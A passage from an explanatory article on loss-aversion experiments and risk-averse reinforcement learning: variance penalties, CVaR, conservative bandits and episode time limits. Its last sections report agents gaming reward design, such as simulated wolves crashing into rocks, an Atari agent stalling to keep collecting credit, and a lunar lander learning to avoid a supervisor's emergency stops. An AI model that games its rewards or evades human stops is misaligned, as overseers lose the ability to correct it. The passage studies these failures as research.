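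Beshears and colleagues then reduced the possible results to a gain of 25% or a loss of 10%, with the same odds. They increased the starting balance so that people could still lose as much money, and let the balance carry over between rounds. With these changes, the effect disappeared. It also disappeared when they replaced the lottery with historical returns from the American stock market, whether or not people had to sell their holdings after each report. In other tests, participants waited a week for each result or three weeks for three results together, and there was no effect even with the original lottery.

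Beshears and colleagues suggested that the original lottery's payoff over three rounds is unusually easy to calculate. With a one-third chance of winning, the obvious forecast is one win and two losses. Someone who stakes $1 on each round would then get back $3.50 for $3, and the losing rounds need no calculation because they return nothing. On this account, people choosing for three rounds at once are more likely to make this calculation. If they also assume that three rounds will closely match the odds, the gamble looks both profitable and safe. The difference could therefore arise without loss aversion.

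An experiment with different odds initially suggested that the effect is fragile. Schwaiger and Hueber (2021), in *Do MTurkers Exhibit Myopic Loss Aversion?*, tested 937 online workers. Only the more attentive workers showed the effect with the original lottery, and it did not appear in a version with a 50% chance of winning.

But the even-odds lottery is a poor test of loss aversion. Under the simple rule from the previous section, an agent accepts one round if λ is below 2.5, and three rounds together if λ is below 7, so most people would presumably accept both offers. The result is therefore compatible with both explanations.

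### The large retest

Schwaiger and colleagues tested which of these changes, if any, removes the effect. They recruited 2,245 students in the Netherlands and Austria, more than in any earlier experiment of this kind, and registered their main analysis in advance. In each of six versions of the experiment, one group made decisions and saw results every round, while the other did both every three rounds. Each group had about 187 people, compared with 42 in the 1997 experiment.

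The versions differed in the size of the possible gains and losses, the number of rounds, and whether students received new money each round or carried a balance forward. The last column in the table gives the effect in standard deviations, so readers can compare experiments with different spreads of investment.

| Possible results | Rounds | Balance carried forward | Extra share invested when deciding every three rounds | Effect size |
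|---|---|---|---|---|
| +250% or −100% | 9 | No | 11.5 points | 0.45 |
| +230% or −90% | 9 | No | 9.9 points | 0.36 |
| +25% or −10% | 9 | No | 7.2 points | 0.27 |
| +25% or −10% | 9 | Yes | 7.8 points | 0.28 |
| +25% or −10% | 30 | No | 7.6 points | 0.29 |
| +25% or −10% | 30 | Yes | 12.0 points | 0.42 |

The effect was statistically significant in all six versions. It also appeared when students couldn't lose their whole stake, which suggests that it doesn't depend on losing rounds returning nothing. Schwaiger and colleagues had expected more rounds and a running balance to weaken the effect by making people think about the long run. They found no significant sign of this, and the version with both features produced the second-largest effect. The estimates were too uncertain to rank the versions, but they ruled out a difference of more than about 0.25 standard deviations from the original.

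They then repeated the analysis in 13,824 ways, varying the statistical model, the control variables and which participants they excluded. The effect was significant at the 5% level in 99.8% of these analyses. This shows that the result doesn't depend on a convenient choice of method. But the analyses were exploratory and all used the same students, so they aren't equivalent to thousands of replications.

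The fourth version in the table uses the same returns and running balance as the version in which Beshears and colleagues found no effect. The simplest explanation for their result is that their experiment was too small. If the true effect is 0.28 standard deviations, an experiment with 40 people in each group has about a 24% chance of detecting it at the 5% level. Combining both waves raises the chance to about 42%. John Beshears was the editor who accepted Schwaiger and colleagues' test, which *Management Science* published in February 2026.

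Small samples have probably also exaggerated the effect. Among the earlier experiments that Schwaiger and colleagues list, those with fewer than 130 people found effects of 0.35 to 0.72 standard deviations, while the effects were 0.15 and 0.28 in two experiments with about 900 people each. A small experiment reaches statistical significance only when it happens to find a large effect, and journals may be less likely to publish results that aren't significant. One experiment with 622 people found an effect of 0.67, but it divided them into groups of about 31.

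The retest doesn't explain the result of the year-long experiment, which was precise enough to exclude even a modest effect. Schwaiger and colleagues suggest several reasons, including the familiar names of the four funds and possible interactions between the treatments that Beshears and colleagues tested together. They also note that going from weekly to half-yearly returns may have changed the pattern of gains and losses less than going from one lottery round to three.

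The retest also doesn't settle what happens when people have to wait for results. Students in it finished all their rounds in about ten minutes and earned about €2.50. In the only direct test of waiting, Beshears and colleagues delayed results by a week, with about 40 people per group. Even if the original lottery's effect were as large as 0.45 standard deviations, a test of that size would fail to detect it almost half the time, so it is still unknown whether a week's delay removes the effect.

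### Is loss aversion the cause?

*Reevaluating evidence on myopic loss aversion* (2009) re-examined the experiments by looking at individual choices instead of averages. An average can rise because a few people change their choices completely or because many people change them a little. Individual choices are a harder test for the theory, because the simple rule predicts that each person will stake everything or nothing. The fuller version of prospect theory predicts the same for this lottery when gains and losses have the same curvature, as they do in Kahneman and Tversky's estimates.

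People don't behave like this. In the experiment by Bellemare and colleagues, students who decided every round staked an average of 56.6% of their money in the first three rounds. If each had staked all or nothing, the standard deviation of their stakes would have been about 50 percentage points, but it was 32, so many of them must have staked something in between. Loss aversion therefore can't be the only thing determining how much people invest.

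It also isn't clear that the most loss-averse people respond most. Beshears and colleagues asked participants whether they would take an even chance of winning $8 or losing $5. Nearly half refused, which is hard to explain unless they were loss-averse and considered the bet by itself. Emails every six months had no significant effect on the investments of these people or of the other participants.

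In the retest, Schwaiger and colleagues found that deciding less often raised investment in the original lottery more among students who said they were willing to take risks. This is compatible with the theory, because very loss-averse people should refuse the lottery whether they judge it over one round or three. But the finding was exploratory and didn't appear in the other versions.

The researchers also asked 982 of the students how they had felt about the investment. Across all six versions, students who saw results every round reported less satisfaction with their choices, but no significant difference in worry, perceived risk, or the size or likelihood of losses. If frequent results reduce risk-taking by making losses more prominent, these students should have rated losses as larger or more likely.

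The expected pattern was clearest in the version with possible results of +230% and −90%, where students who saw every round separately worried more and thought losses more likely. The pattern reversed in the thirty-round version with a running balance. Students who decided every three rounds rated losses as larger and more likely, yet invested 12 points more. Schwaiger and colleagues suggest that these students may have felt more confident that later gains would make up for early losses. If so, deciding less often can encourage risk-taking without making losses seem smaller.

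## What changes when a learning agent is penalised or checked at every step?

A reinforcement learner that maximises its expected total reward behaves the same no matter how often someone adds up its results, as long as the sums affect nothing else. This changes if designers penalise variation in each step's reward or set a minimum it must meet at every check. A learner can also become too cautious by accident if it drops an option after a few bad results.

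### Penalising variation

Designers often make a learner cautious by subtracting a multiple of the variance from its expected reward. They usually use the variance of the return, which measures how much the total reward differs between runs. In *Risk-Averse Trust Region Optimization for Reward-Volatility Reduction*, Bisi, Sabbioni and colleagues (2019) proposed penalising the variance of single-step rewards instead, which they called reward volatility.

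Write r_t for the reward at step t, γ for the discount factor and J for the discounted average reward per step, so that the expected return is J/(1 − γ). Then

return variance: σ² = E[(Σ γᵗ r_t − J/(1 − γ))²]

reward volatility: ν² = (1 − γ) E[Σ γᵗ (r_t − J)²].

If every run is identical, the return variance is zero, but the volatility can still be large because it measures how far each reward is from the average reward.

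Bisi and colleagues illustrate this with a task that has two actions and no randomness. Action a gives a reward of −1 and then 1/γ one step later, while action b gives −10 and then 10/γ. After discounting, the two rewards from each action cancel, so repeating either action gives a return of 0 with a variance of 0. But the reward volatility is 1/γ for a and 100/γ for b. A learner penalised for volatility therefore chooses a, while one penalised for return variance is indifferent.

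If b is slightly better, so that each two-step cycle of b earns 0.1 and each cycle of a earns 0.05, a penalty on return variance is still zero and the learner chooses b. With γ at 0.9, a volatility penalty with a weight of about 0.00024 is enough to make it choose a.

Bisi and colleagues describe the −10 as a short-term risk, but the learner can predict both the −10 and the next reward, which makes up for it. In this example, the penalty works as a preference for smooth rewards.

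The same preference affects the agent that can accept a loss of 10 now to gain 1 at each of nineteen later steps. Suppose it scores each policy, without discounting, by the mean of its period totals minus a weight times their variance. A policy that never accepts the loss scores 0.

| Steps per period | Mean | Variance | Agent refuses to pay if the weight is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 5.75 | 0.08 |
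| 5 | 2.25 | 22.69 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 4.5 | 30.25 | 0.15 |
| 20 | 9 | 0 | no limit |

### When the per-step penalty is the weaker one

Bisi and colleagues prove that

σ² ≤ ν²/(1 − γ)².

The proof uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, by which (Σ γᵗ r_t)² is at most Σ γᵗ times Σ γᵗ r_t². Since Σ γᵗ equals 1/(1 − γ), taking expectations and subtracting the squared mean gives the result. A learner with low reward volatility therefore can't have a very high return variance. But a learner with high reward volatility can still have a low return variance, just as a share price can swing wildly all day and finish where it started.

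The bound is often loose. If rewards are independent with the same mean and variance, and γ is 0.99, the bound is 199 times the actual return variance. It equals the actual variance when a single event determines every reward in a run.

Penalising the variance of each step separately overstates risks that cancel out over time and understates risks that persist. When risks persist, a per-step penalty can therefore make a learner less cautious than a penalty on the total would. Suppose that one coin toss decides whether an agent earns 1.1 at each of twenty steps or loses 0.9 at each. The expected total is 2. Each step has a variance of 1, so the twenty variances add up to 20, but the variance of the total is 400 because the same toss decides every step. If the penalty is 0.05 times the variance, the per-step penalties add up to 1, which is less than the expected total, so the agent accepts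 the gamble. A penalty on the total is 20, so the agent refuses.

### What the experiments found

In the first experiment by Bisi and colleagues, a learner divided a simulated portfolio between a safe asset and a riskier one that could default and paid out only at maturity. Its reward at each step was the change in its liquid money, so every purchase of the riskier asset counted as an immediate loss. Penalising the volatility of these per-step rewards still gave almost the same long-run trade-off between expected return and return variance as penalising return variance directly, and it reduced reward volatility more.

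The second experiment used daily prices of the S&P 500 index from the 1980s to 2019. The learner could buy, sell or stay out of the market, and paid a fee whenever it changed position. The new algorithm achieved better combinations of return and volatility than a simpler method that reshaped each reward. But both methods worked on individual rewards, so the experiment doesn't show how a penalty on the whole run would have compared.

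Caution can reduce performance in other tasks. Zhang, Liu and Whiteson (2021), in *Mean-Variance Policy Iteration for Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, added a per-step variance penalty to TD3, a standard risk-neutral algorithm, and trained the modified version on eight simulated robot tasks with noisy actions.

| Task | Change in mean return | Change in return variance |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | −44% | −98% |
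| Walker2d | −55% | −88% |
| Ant | −53% | −96% |
| Hopper | −3% | −71% |
| Swimmer | −2% | −53% |

In the other three tasks, the mean changed by no more than 1%. How much reward a learner loses by being cautious therefore depends heavily on the task. The Hopper learner's return became much steadier with almost no loss of reward, while the first three learners lost about half their reward.

Zhang and colleagues also tested methods that penalised the variance of the return over a whole run, but these learned almost nothing in nearly all tasks. The results therefore don't show whether a whole-run penalty would reduce reward less than a per-step penalty if the learner could train on it properly.

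Per-step penalties are easier to train on because they can take the form of an ordinary reward. Zhang and colleagues first estimate the policy's average reward, y. With k as the weight of the penalty, they then replace each reward r with

r − kr² + 2kry

and train a standard algorithm on the result, before updating y and repeating. A penalty on the whole run instead requires the square of the return, which makes the updates very noisy.

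This practical advantage may matter less now. *Measures of Variability for Risk-averse Policy Gradient* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2025) compared nine ways to penalise the spread of the whole return. Measures based on variance made training unstable, but others worked consistently, including Gini deviation, which is half the average absolute difference between the returns of two independent runs. Designers who care about the total return can therefore penalise its spread without using variance.

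Sometimes each day's result matters as well as the total. In *CVA Hedging by Risk-Averse Stochastic-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, Daluiso, Pinciroli and colleagues (2023) train a learner to protect a bank against changes in the value of its potential losses from a trading partner's default. These changes affect the bank's profit and loss long before any default. The learner is penalised for reward volatility, the variation in its step-by-step rewards, because this matches how the bank measures performance. If a bad day does harm even when a good one follows, a penalty based only on the total would miss that harm.

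### Planning for the worst at every step

Penalising variance penalises unusually good results as well as bad ones. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average of the worst outcomes, such as the worst 5% or the worst half. Static CVaR applies this average to the total for the whole run.

Nested CVaR applies CVaR at every step, starting with the last. It replaces the uncertain result of that step with the average of its worst outcomes. It then treats that average as certain when valuing the step before, and repeats this back to the first step.

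Take Samuelson's coin toss, which wins $200 or loses $100, and a learner that looks at the worst half of outcomes:

| Number of tosses | Static CVaR | Nested CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −$100 | −$100 |
| 2 | −$50 | −$200 |
| 10 | +$131 | −$1,000 |

For two tosses, the worst half of the possible totals averages −$50, because it is an even chance of −$200 or +$100. The nested rule adds the worst half of the second toss, −$100, to the worst half of the first, also −$100, and so values the pair at −$200. With ten tosses, it values the series as if the learner were certain to lose every toss, although the chance of this is 1 in 1,024. A learner using the nested rule would refuse a series of any length.

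Static CVaR avoids this compounding, but a learner that uses it may later depart from its own plan. Suppose it must first win or lose $1,000 on a coin toss, and can then choose whether to take Samuelson's toss. Before starting, it decides what to do if it loses the first toss. The runs that begin with this loss are exactly the worst half of all outcomes. Taking the second toss would turn −$1,000 into either −$800 or −$1,100, which average −$950, so it plans to take the toss.

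Once the learner has lost the $1,000, it recalculates. The worst half of the remaining outcomes is a further loss of $100, so it refuses the second toss. To keep to its original plan, it would have to remember its losses and change its level of caution, averaging over both results of the second toss instead of only the bad one. A learner using the nested rule doesn't have this problem, because its plan already contains the choices it will make when it recalculates later.

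### Reshaping each reward

A simpler way to make a learner cautious is to change each reward before training. Bisi and colleagues used the formula (1 − e^(−cr))/c as a comparison in their experiments, where r is the reward and a larger c means more caution. With c at 0.2, a loss of 10 scores −31.9 and each gain of 1 scores about 0.9. The nineteen gains together score only 17.2, so the agent won't accept the loss. Applying the same formula once to the total of 9 gives a positive score for any c, so the agent accepts it.

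Designers can also unintentionally change how much risk a learner takes. DeepMind's DQN, a program that learned to play Atari games, clipped every reward to between −1 and 1 so that the same training settings would work for games with very different scores.

Clipping each reward to between −1 and 1 discourages gambles that depend on large wins. With rewards in dollars, Samuelson's toss becomes an even chance of 1 or −1. Its average falls from $50 to zero, so a hundred tosses have the same average total as one. Clipping also encourages gambles that risk large losses. An agent that loses 10 and then gains 1 five times loses 5 overall, but its clipped rewards add up to −1 + 5 = 4, so it learns to make the trade. Clipping only the final total would at least preserve its sign.

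### Staying close to a baseline

Designers can also limit how badly the learner may perform without changing its rewards. Much of the theory concerns bandits, problems in which a learner repeatedly chooses among several options without knowing their average rewards. In a conservative bandit, the learner must never do much worse than a baseline, such as the recommendation system a company already uses.

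*Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* (Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2020) requires the learner's expected total reward to stay above 1 − α times the baseline's. In the standard version, this must hold after every round. The requirement applies to the running total, so the learner can do badly in one round if it has built up enough of a margin.

If the baseline earns 0.5 a round and α is 0.05, the floor rises by 0.475 a round, and each round of playing the baseline adds 0.025 to the margin. An untested option might earn nothing, so the learner needs a margin of 0.475 before it can try one, which takes 19 rounds of playing the baseline.

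The algorithm has three steps in each round:

1. It uses past results to work out a range of plausible average rewards for each option.
2. It finds the options that would keep the total above the floor even if their true average were at the bottom of this range.
3. Among these, it picks the option with the highest plausible reward, or the baseline if no option qualifies or looks better.

Earlier algorithms considered only the most promising option and returned to the baseline if that option wasn't safe. Garcelon and colleagues instead let the learner choose among the options that are safe, which may teach it more than another round of the baseline. They also use a tighter estimate of how much the learner has earned so far. In simulations with ten options, these changes reduced regret by more than half compared with an earlier algorithm, even in the problem where they helped least.

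The floor seems to increase regret mostly because the learner is unsure whether it is meeting the floor. When Garcelon and colleagues let a simulated learner see exactly whether it was, its regret was almost as low as without a floor. A real learner has to infer this from noisy rewards, so it keeps a much larger margin above the floor than it needs.

### Why a known gap between checks frees the learner

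Garcelon and colleagues then consider a manager who checks the total only every T rounds. The total may now fall below the floor between checks, as long as the learner can recover by the next one. The learner therefore tries an option only if playing the baseline from then until the next check would bring the total back above the floor.

With the same numbers and T at 100, a learner checked only at the end can explore in the first five rounds even if it earns nothing in them, because playing the baseline for the remaining 95 rounds earns 47.5, which is exactly the floor. A learner checked every round is also guaranteed only 5% of rounds for exploring, but it must play the baseline 19 times before each attempt. The learner checked at the end can explore first and use what it finds for the rest of the period. It can explore more if the untested options earn something, as they usually will.

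The regret bound depends on this guaranteed number of early rounds, which is

T̃ = T × αμ_l / ((1 − α)μ_h + αμ_l),

where μ_l and μ_h are the lowest and highest average rewards that the baseline can have in a round. Here both are 0.5, so T̃ is 5. When T̃ is large enough, the floor adds an amount to the bound proportional to

max{A√(T̃ × L) + μ_h − ½αμ_l T̃, 0},

where A depends on the noise and the number of features that describe the options, and L is a logarithm that grows slowly with T̃. The first term reflects the learner's uncertainty about its total, which grows roughly with the square root of T̃. The amount it can recover before the next check grows in proportion to T̃. In a long enough period, the recovery outweighs the uncertainty, the maximum is zero, and the bound is the same as for a learner without a floor.

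However, the formula requires millions of rounds between checks, even with a single feature, when α is 0.05, the baseline reward is 0.5 and the chance of error is 1%. The experiments were much shorter, so they show only whether fewer checks reduce regret. In simulations of 20,000 rounds, regret moved closer to that of an unrestricted learner as T increased. Some difference remained even with a single check at the end, because the algorithm still used pessimistic estimates and rejected some good options.

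Another experiment used people's ratings of 40 jokes, with the tenth-best joke as the baseline. Garcelon and colleagues ran it for 100,000 rounds, checking the learner every 5,000, 10,000 or 12,000 rounds. Again, with fewer checks, the learner's performance was closer to that of an unrestricted learner.

The learner benefits only if it knows something about when the next check will come. If it knows the minimum gap between checks, it can use that in place of T. If the gaps are random but it knows the odds, it can plan for a length that the actual gap is unlikely to fall short of. But if a check could come at any time, it can't rely on having any rounds left to recover, so it must stay above the floor after every round. Unannounced yearly checks can therefore make the learner as cautious as daily ones.

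### Floors for each round and each episode

These guarantees concern expected rewards. A checker that uses actual rewards also penalises bad luck, and does so more often when periods are short. An option that gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.6, and 0 otherwise, averages 0.6 per round, which is above a floor of 0.475. It would still fail 40% of checks on single rounds, but only about 0.5% of checks on the total for a hundred rounds.

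In *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020) reject a floor on actual rewards because even the best policy could break it through bad luck. They also explain that a floor is easier to meet in a bandit, where playing the baseline always rebuilds the margin above it. In other settings, an exploratory action may leave the learner in a bad state, such as an empty warehouse, where even the baseline performs poorly for a while.

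By their bounds, a learner in a continuing task may have to follow the baseline for a number of steps that grows with the square root of the run's length. In episodes of fixed length, the number of cautious episodes grows only logarithmically. It is not known whether a better algorithm could avoid the extra caution in continuing tasks. In their simulation of inventory control, the restricted learner never fell below the floor but took longer to find good policies, especially when the floor was tight. An unrestricted learner found them sooner but was below the floor for a significant share of the early steps.

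A floor on the running total lets a learner offset a bad episode with the margin it built up in earlier good ones. This may be unacceptable if a single bad episode can do lasting damage, as when a robot falls while learning to walk. *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2023) therefore requires every episode's expected reward to exceed a fixed minimum, however well earlier episodes went.

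The algorithm explores within each episode. It considers policies that follow the baseline for the first few steps and then switch to an optimistic policy. It looks for the earliest switch it can show is safe, and then sometimes switches one step earlier, which uses up the remaining margin. As it learns more, the switch moves towards the start of the episode. A floor on every step would rule out some of these plans, because the learner couldn't offset a low reward at one step with higher rewards later in the episode.

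Li and colleagues prove that the episode floor increases total regret by an amount that doesn't grow with the number of episodes, apart from logarithmic factors. The main part of this increase is proportional to Δ₀/κ², where κ is how far the floor lies below the baseline's expected reward and Δ₀ is how far the baseline lies below the best policy. For a floor on the running total, the corresponding term in the best possible bound is Δ₀/(κ(κ + Δ₀)).

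They call the difference a small constant factor, but the ratio of these terms is 1 + Δ₀/κ. If the baseline falls short of the best policy by 1 and the floor allows a drop of only 0.1, the ratio is 11. In their experiments, which used a small artificial environment with three steps per episode, a tighter floor also delayed learning.

A second algorithm from the same work flips a weighted coin before each episode to choose between the baseline and the optimistic policy. The average of the two policies' performance, weighted by the coin's odds, meets the floor, but the policy chosen for a given episode may not. This algorithm learned slightly faster than the first, but its guarantee for any particular episode is weaker.

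### Giving up after early bad results

A learner that must stay above a floor may have to wait before it explores, but it can still discover that an option is good. If it abandons options that start badly, it may never learn that some of them are good. The organisation theorists Jerker Denrell and James March named this the hot stove effect in 2001, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid and never sat on one again, even a cold one.

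The effect needs no dislike of losses. Suppose that a learner doesn't know the odds of Samuelson's toss and takes it repeatedly, but gives up for good if its running total is below zero when it checks. Write p for the chance that a learner checking after every toss will ever give up. It gives up immediately with probability ½. Otherwise it is $200 ahead and must fall by $100 three times in all to go below zero, which has probability p³. So

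p = ½ + ½p³,

and the relevant solution is (√5 − 1)/2, or about 62%. Most learners therefore abandon a gamble that earns $50 a toss on average. If they check only after every ten tosses, about 19% ever give up. If they check after every hundred, fewer than 1 in 2,000 do.

A learner that abandons a good option after a bad start tends to keep avoiding it, because it stops collecting the evidence that would correct the mistake. If a bad option starts well, the learner keeps choosing it and eventually finds out that it's bad. This avoidance affects options with variable rewards most, because they're more likely to start badly. It can't explain the first-round difference in the original lottery experiment with people.

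The optimistic rule in bandit algorithms reduces the problem. After one lost toss, the plausible range for the average reward is still wide, so the learner will probably try the toss again. It stops choosing the toss only when it has enough evidence that another option is better.

Waiting longer between checks also helps, but the learner loses more when the option really is bad. Suppose the toss instead wins $100 or loses $200. A learner that checks after every toss will give up after losing $100 or $200 in total, while one that waits for a hundred tosses will lose $5,000 on average before its first check.

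## How do episode boundaries change the risks an agent takes?

An agent can still receive rewards after its results are evaluated, but not after the episode ends. It may therefore refuse a good investment whose returns would come after the end, or take a risk whose harms would come too late to reduce its reward. An agent that can influence when the episode ends may also try to end it sooner or delay it.

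In most reinforcement learners, the boundary works through a single number. The learner estimates the value of each state, which is the return it expects from that state onwards. After a step that brings a reward r and leads to a new state s′, it moves its estimate for the old state towards the target

r + γV(s′),

where γ is the discount factor and V(s′) is its current estimate for the new state. Researchers call this bootstrapping, because the learner uses one of its own estimates in place of rewards it hasn't received yet. If the step ends the episode, the target is r alone, since the value after the end is zero. White shows that a designer can get the same target without a special final state, by letting the last step lead back to the start and setting the discount factor to 0 for that one step.

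### Real endings and time limits

A run can stop because the task is over, as when a robot falls and can't get up. This is termination. It can also stop because the trainer cuts it off after a fixed number of steps, although the task could go on. This is truncation, and trainers use it because fresh starts show the learner more of its environment. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2018), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the right target depends on whether the time limit belongs to the task:

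| Task | Target at termination | Target at the time limit | Target at other steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasts a fixed time | r | r | r + γV(s′, time left) |
| Could go on after the limit | r | r + γV(s′) | r + γV(s′) |

When a task has no time limit but training is split into episodes, a common mistake is to treat the end of each episode as the end of the task. Suppose an agent can give up 10 units of reward now to gain 1 at every later step, the gains never stop, and the discount factor γ is 0.95. The gains are worth 0.95/(1 − 0.95) = 19 now, so the trade has a net value of 9. Now suppose the agent trains in episodes of ten steps and can make the trade on the first step.

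| How the learner treats the tenth step | Estimated value of paying |
|---|---|
| As an interruption | +9.0 |
| As the end, knowing how many steps are left | −3.0 |
| As the end, not knowing how many steps are left | −3.9 |

A learner that doesn't know how much time is left does worst because it sees the same state followed sometimes by more gains and sometimes by nothing. It averages the two, as if the gains had a one in nine chance of ending permanently at each step. It would start giving up reward to get these gains only once runs lasted 23 steps, whereas a learner that knows the time left would start at 16.

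The same mistake makes an agent overvalue immediate gains that lead to later losses. Gaining 10 now and losing 1 at every later step is really worth −9, but a learner that treats the tenth step as the end values it at +3 or more. Misreading a time limit therefore biases an agent towards actions with early gains and late losses, rather than making it cautious or reckless in general.

Current software distinguishes termination from truncation. *rl-triton* (2026), which describes a library of fast reinforcement learning routines, uses a value of zero after termination and an estimated value after truncation. *Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) uses another remedy, letting each run continue past its nominal limit. If no reward is larger than r_max and the discount factor is γ, the rewards still missing after n extra steps are worth at most r_max × γⁿ/(1 − γ). With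 rewards of up to 1 and γ at 0.95, 59 extra steps bring this bound below 1.

### Agents that know how much time is left

When the task really ends at the time limit, the best action can depend on how much time remains. Pardo and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which an agent can stay put for no reward or jump for a reward of 1. Jumping lands it in a trap, where it receives a penalty of 1 at every later step. An agent that knows the time left learns to jump only at the last step, so it gets the reward without any penalty. An agent that doesn't know the time left can do no better than stay put.

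In another of their tasks, a car is stuck in a queue, nine places from its exit, and earns a reward of 1 if it gets there in time. At each step it can stay in the queue, which moves it forward one place half the time, or overtake, which moves it forward 80% of the time but has a 10% chance of a crash that ends the run. With no time limit, staying in the queue would almost always be best, since the car would eventually reach the exit without risking a crash.

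Suppose the car is one place from the exit, and an overtaking attempt that neither succeeds nor crashes leaves it where it was. With one step left, it should overtake, because this gives it an 80% chance of reaching the exit, compared with 50% if it waits. With two steps left, it should wait first and overtake only if the queue hasn't moved. This succeeds 90% of the time, compared with 88% for overtaking straight away. The agent takes more risk as the deadline approaches, although its objective hasn't changed and places no value on risk itself.

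Pardo and colleagues trained agents on this task with PPO, a widely used learning algorithm. Agents that could see the remaining time learned to switch between waiting and overtaking at the right moments. The other agents learned fixed mixtures of the two, which varied with the random numbers used in training.

The researchers also compared the two kinds of agent on 19 simulated control tasks. Knowing the time improved results on many of them, especially without discounting, where agents that didn't know the time often became unstable. On Hopper, a one-legged robot rewarded for moving forward, the time-aware agent learned to throw itself forward just before the time limit. This gained some extra distance in a 300-step run, but the robot would have fallen if the simulation had continued, so the strategy would be a poor one if the robot were needed afterwards.

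### Learning beyond the cut

Agents trained in short runs can still learn to plan beyond them if they bootstrap when a run is cut off, meaning that they count the reward they estimate would have followed. Pardo and colleagues tested this on a grid with two goals, worth 50 and 20 points, where each move loses a point and each run lasts at most three steps. An agent trained to do its best within three steps goes to the nearer goal if it has time and otherwise stays still. An agent that bootstraps at the limit always heads for the 50-point goal. It can learn this from three-step runs because runs that start near the goal raise its value estimates for the surrounding cells, and later runs use those estimates to update cells further away.

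The method also worked on harder tasks. A Hopper agent trained in runs of 200 steps could keep hopping for at least a million steps. In a task where a ball pushes a cube to one target after another, agents trained in runs of 50 steps, enough for about one target, reached far more targets over 1,000 steps if they had bootstrapped at the limit.

However, bootstrapping replaces the missing rewards with an estimate, which may be badly wrong if the learner has never seen what happens after the cutoff. Pardo and colleagues therefore recommend starting runs from a wide range of states, so that some begin where others stop. This is harder to arrange when a project yields reward only after a long sequence of steps and no short run can start partway through it.

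### Leaving early and stalling

In the cases so far, the trainer decides when a run stops. If the agent can influence this, the sign of the per-step reward matters. Adding a constant c to every reward adds c × N to the total of a run lasting N steps. When N is fixed, this doesn't change which policy is best, because every policy gains the same amount. When the agent can choose N, a positive c rewards it for prolonging the run and a negative c for ending it sooner.

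Suppose an agent earns 3 for finishing a task in five steps and nothing for dawdling until the episode ends at step fifty. If the designer adds 0.1 to the reward for every step, finishing earns 3.5 and dawdling earns 5, so the agent dawdles. If the designer instead subtracts 1 for every step to encourage speed, finishing earns −2, while an accident that ends the episode after one step earns −1, so the agent has a reason to cause an accident.

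In ChinAI's *The AI Wolf Refuses to Play the Game*, a translation of a Chinese news article, a designer describes simulated wolves that gained 10 points for catching a sheep, lost 1 for hitting a rock and lost 0.1 for each second that passed. After early training, the wolves were getting worse at catching sheep, and one had learned to run into a boulder. If a crash ended the run, as the story implies, a wolf that crashed at once lost 1 point, while a wolf that chased sheep for 20 seconds without catching one lost 2. Chasing was worthwhile only if the wolf had more than a 10% chance of a catch. Practice might have made its chances much better, but it couldn't get that practice if it kept crashing.

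This is a designer's anecdote, not a controlled experiment. Researchers have studied the same problem more carefully in imitation learning, where an agent learns from demonstrations. In one common method, a second network, called the discriminator, scores how closely each action resembles an expert's, and the agent's reward is based on that score. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, show that the usual formulas for turning the score into a reward have a built-in bias towards long or short runs, because one gives only positive rewards and another only negative ones.

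Their example of the positive kind has a starting state, a middle state and a goal. The expert goes straight to the goal in two steps. An agent can instead go back from the middle to the start and repeat the first step, collecting its reward twice before finishing. With γ at 0.99, the direct route earns more reward only if the first step's reward is less than about 2% of the last step's. Here it is about 63%, so the detour earns more reward even though the step back earns nothing.

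A positive reward at every step can make an agent look competent without teaching it the task. Kostrikov and colleagues gave a Hopper agent the same reward whatever it did, so it learned from the expert only that runs should last. It still reached about a third of the expert's score, better than an agent that copied the expert's actions. The same kind of reward failed completely when a robot arm had to reach a block as fast as possible, even with 600 human demonstrations. The arm succeeded once the researchers let the learner estimate a reward for the state after an episode ends, instead of fixing that reward at zero.

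*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls the two tendencies survival bias and termination bias. *DERAIL* (2020) tests for them with two simple tasks. In both, the agent can move back and forth until time runs out or leave early, but each step earns 1 in one task and −1 in the other. An algorithm whose agent always leaves early passes the −1 task but fails the other, so a good score on a single task may only mean that the algorithm's bias suited that task.

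Positive rewards can also lead to stalling when the agent collects them for getting close to its goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an earlier experiment with the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, where the agent had to climb a ladder on its way to a key. A learned reward function gave credit for reaching the top rung. Finishing the level would have ended the game, so the agent stayed on the top rung indefinitely and kept collecting the credit.

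Some designers deliberately end episodes early so that the agent earns zero reward afterwards. In *DeepMimic* (2018), which trains animated characters to copy human movements, a run ends as soon as the character's head or torso touches the ground. The character earns nothing for the time that was left, which discourages falling. Ending the run also avoids filling early training with characters struggling on the floor. But losing the remaining rewards deters falling only if they would have been positive. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) proves a general version of this for an idealised agent. Because death has an implicit value of zero, lowering the whole range of rewards can turn an agent that avoids death into one that seeks it.

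### When a person stops the run

A human supervisor's emergency stop also ends a run early, and how the learner records the stop can matter more than any penalty for it. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) tested this with a simulated lunar lander that had already learned to land from demonstrations. They continued its training with a reward of zero for everything, including being stopped, so its behaviour should have stayed the same.

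When each stop was recorded as a termination, the lander learned to avoid being stopped and its success rate collapsed. Ending early removed all the value that the algorithm expected to follow, and this loss outweighed the part of the objective that kept the lander close to its original behaviour. The proposed solution is to record each stop as a truncation. If e is 1 when the supervisor intervenes and 0 otherwise, the target for a stop changes from −e to −e + γV(s′). The agent then receives a fixed penalty for being stopped, but the target still includes the value expected afterwards.

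An agent doesn't learn what it should do instead just from correctly recorded stops. When the supervisor stepped in only if the lander came down too fast near the ground, an agent trained only to avoid intervention stayed away from the ground. This looks like the excessive caution that comes from recording stops incorrectly, but the cause is a reward that doesn't include landing, not the episode boundary. Pronovost and colleagues got successful landings by also rewarding the agent for staying close to its earlier policy.

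### Caution and gambling near ruin

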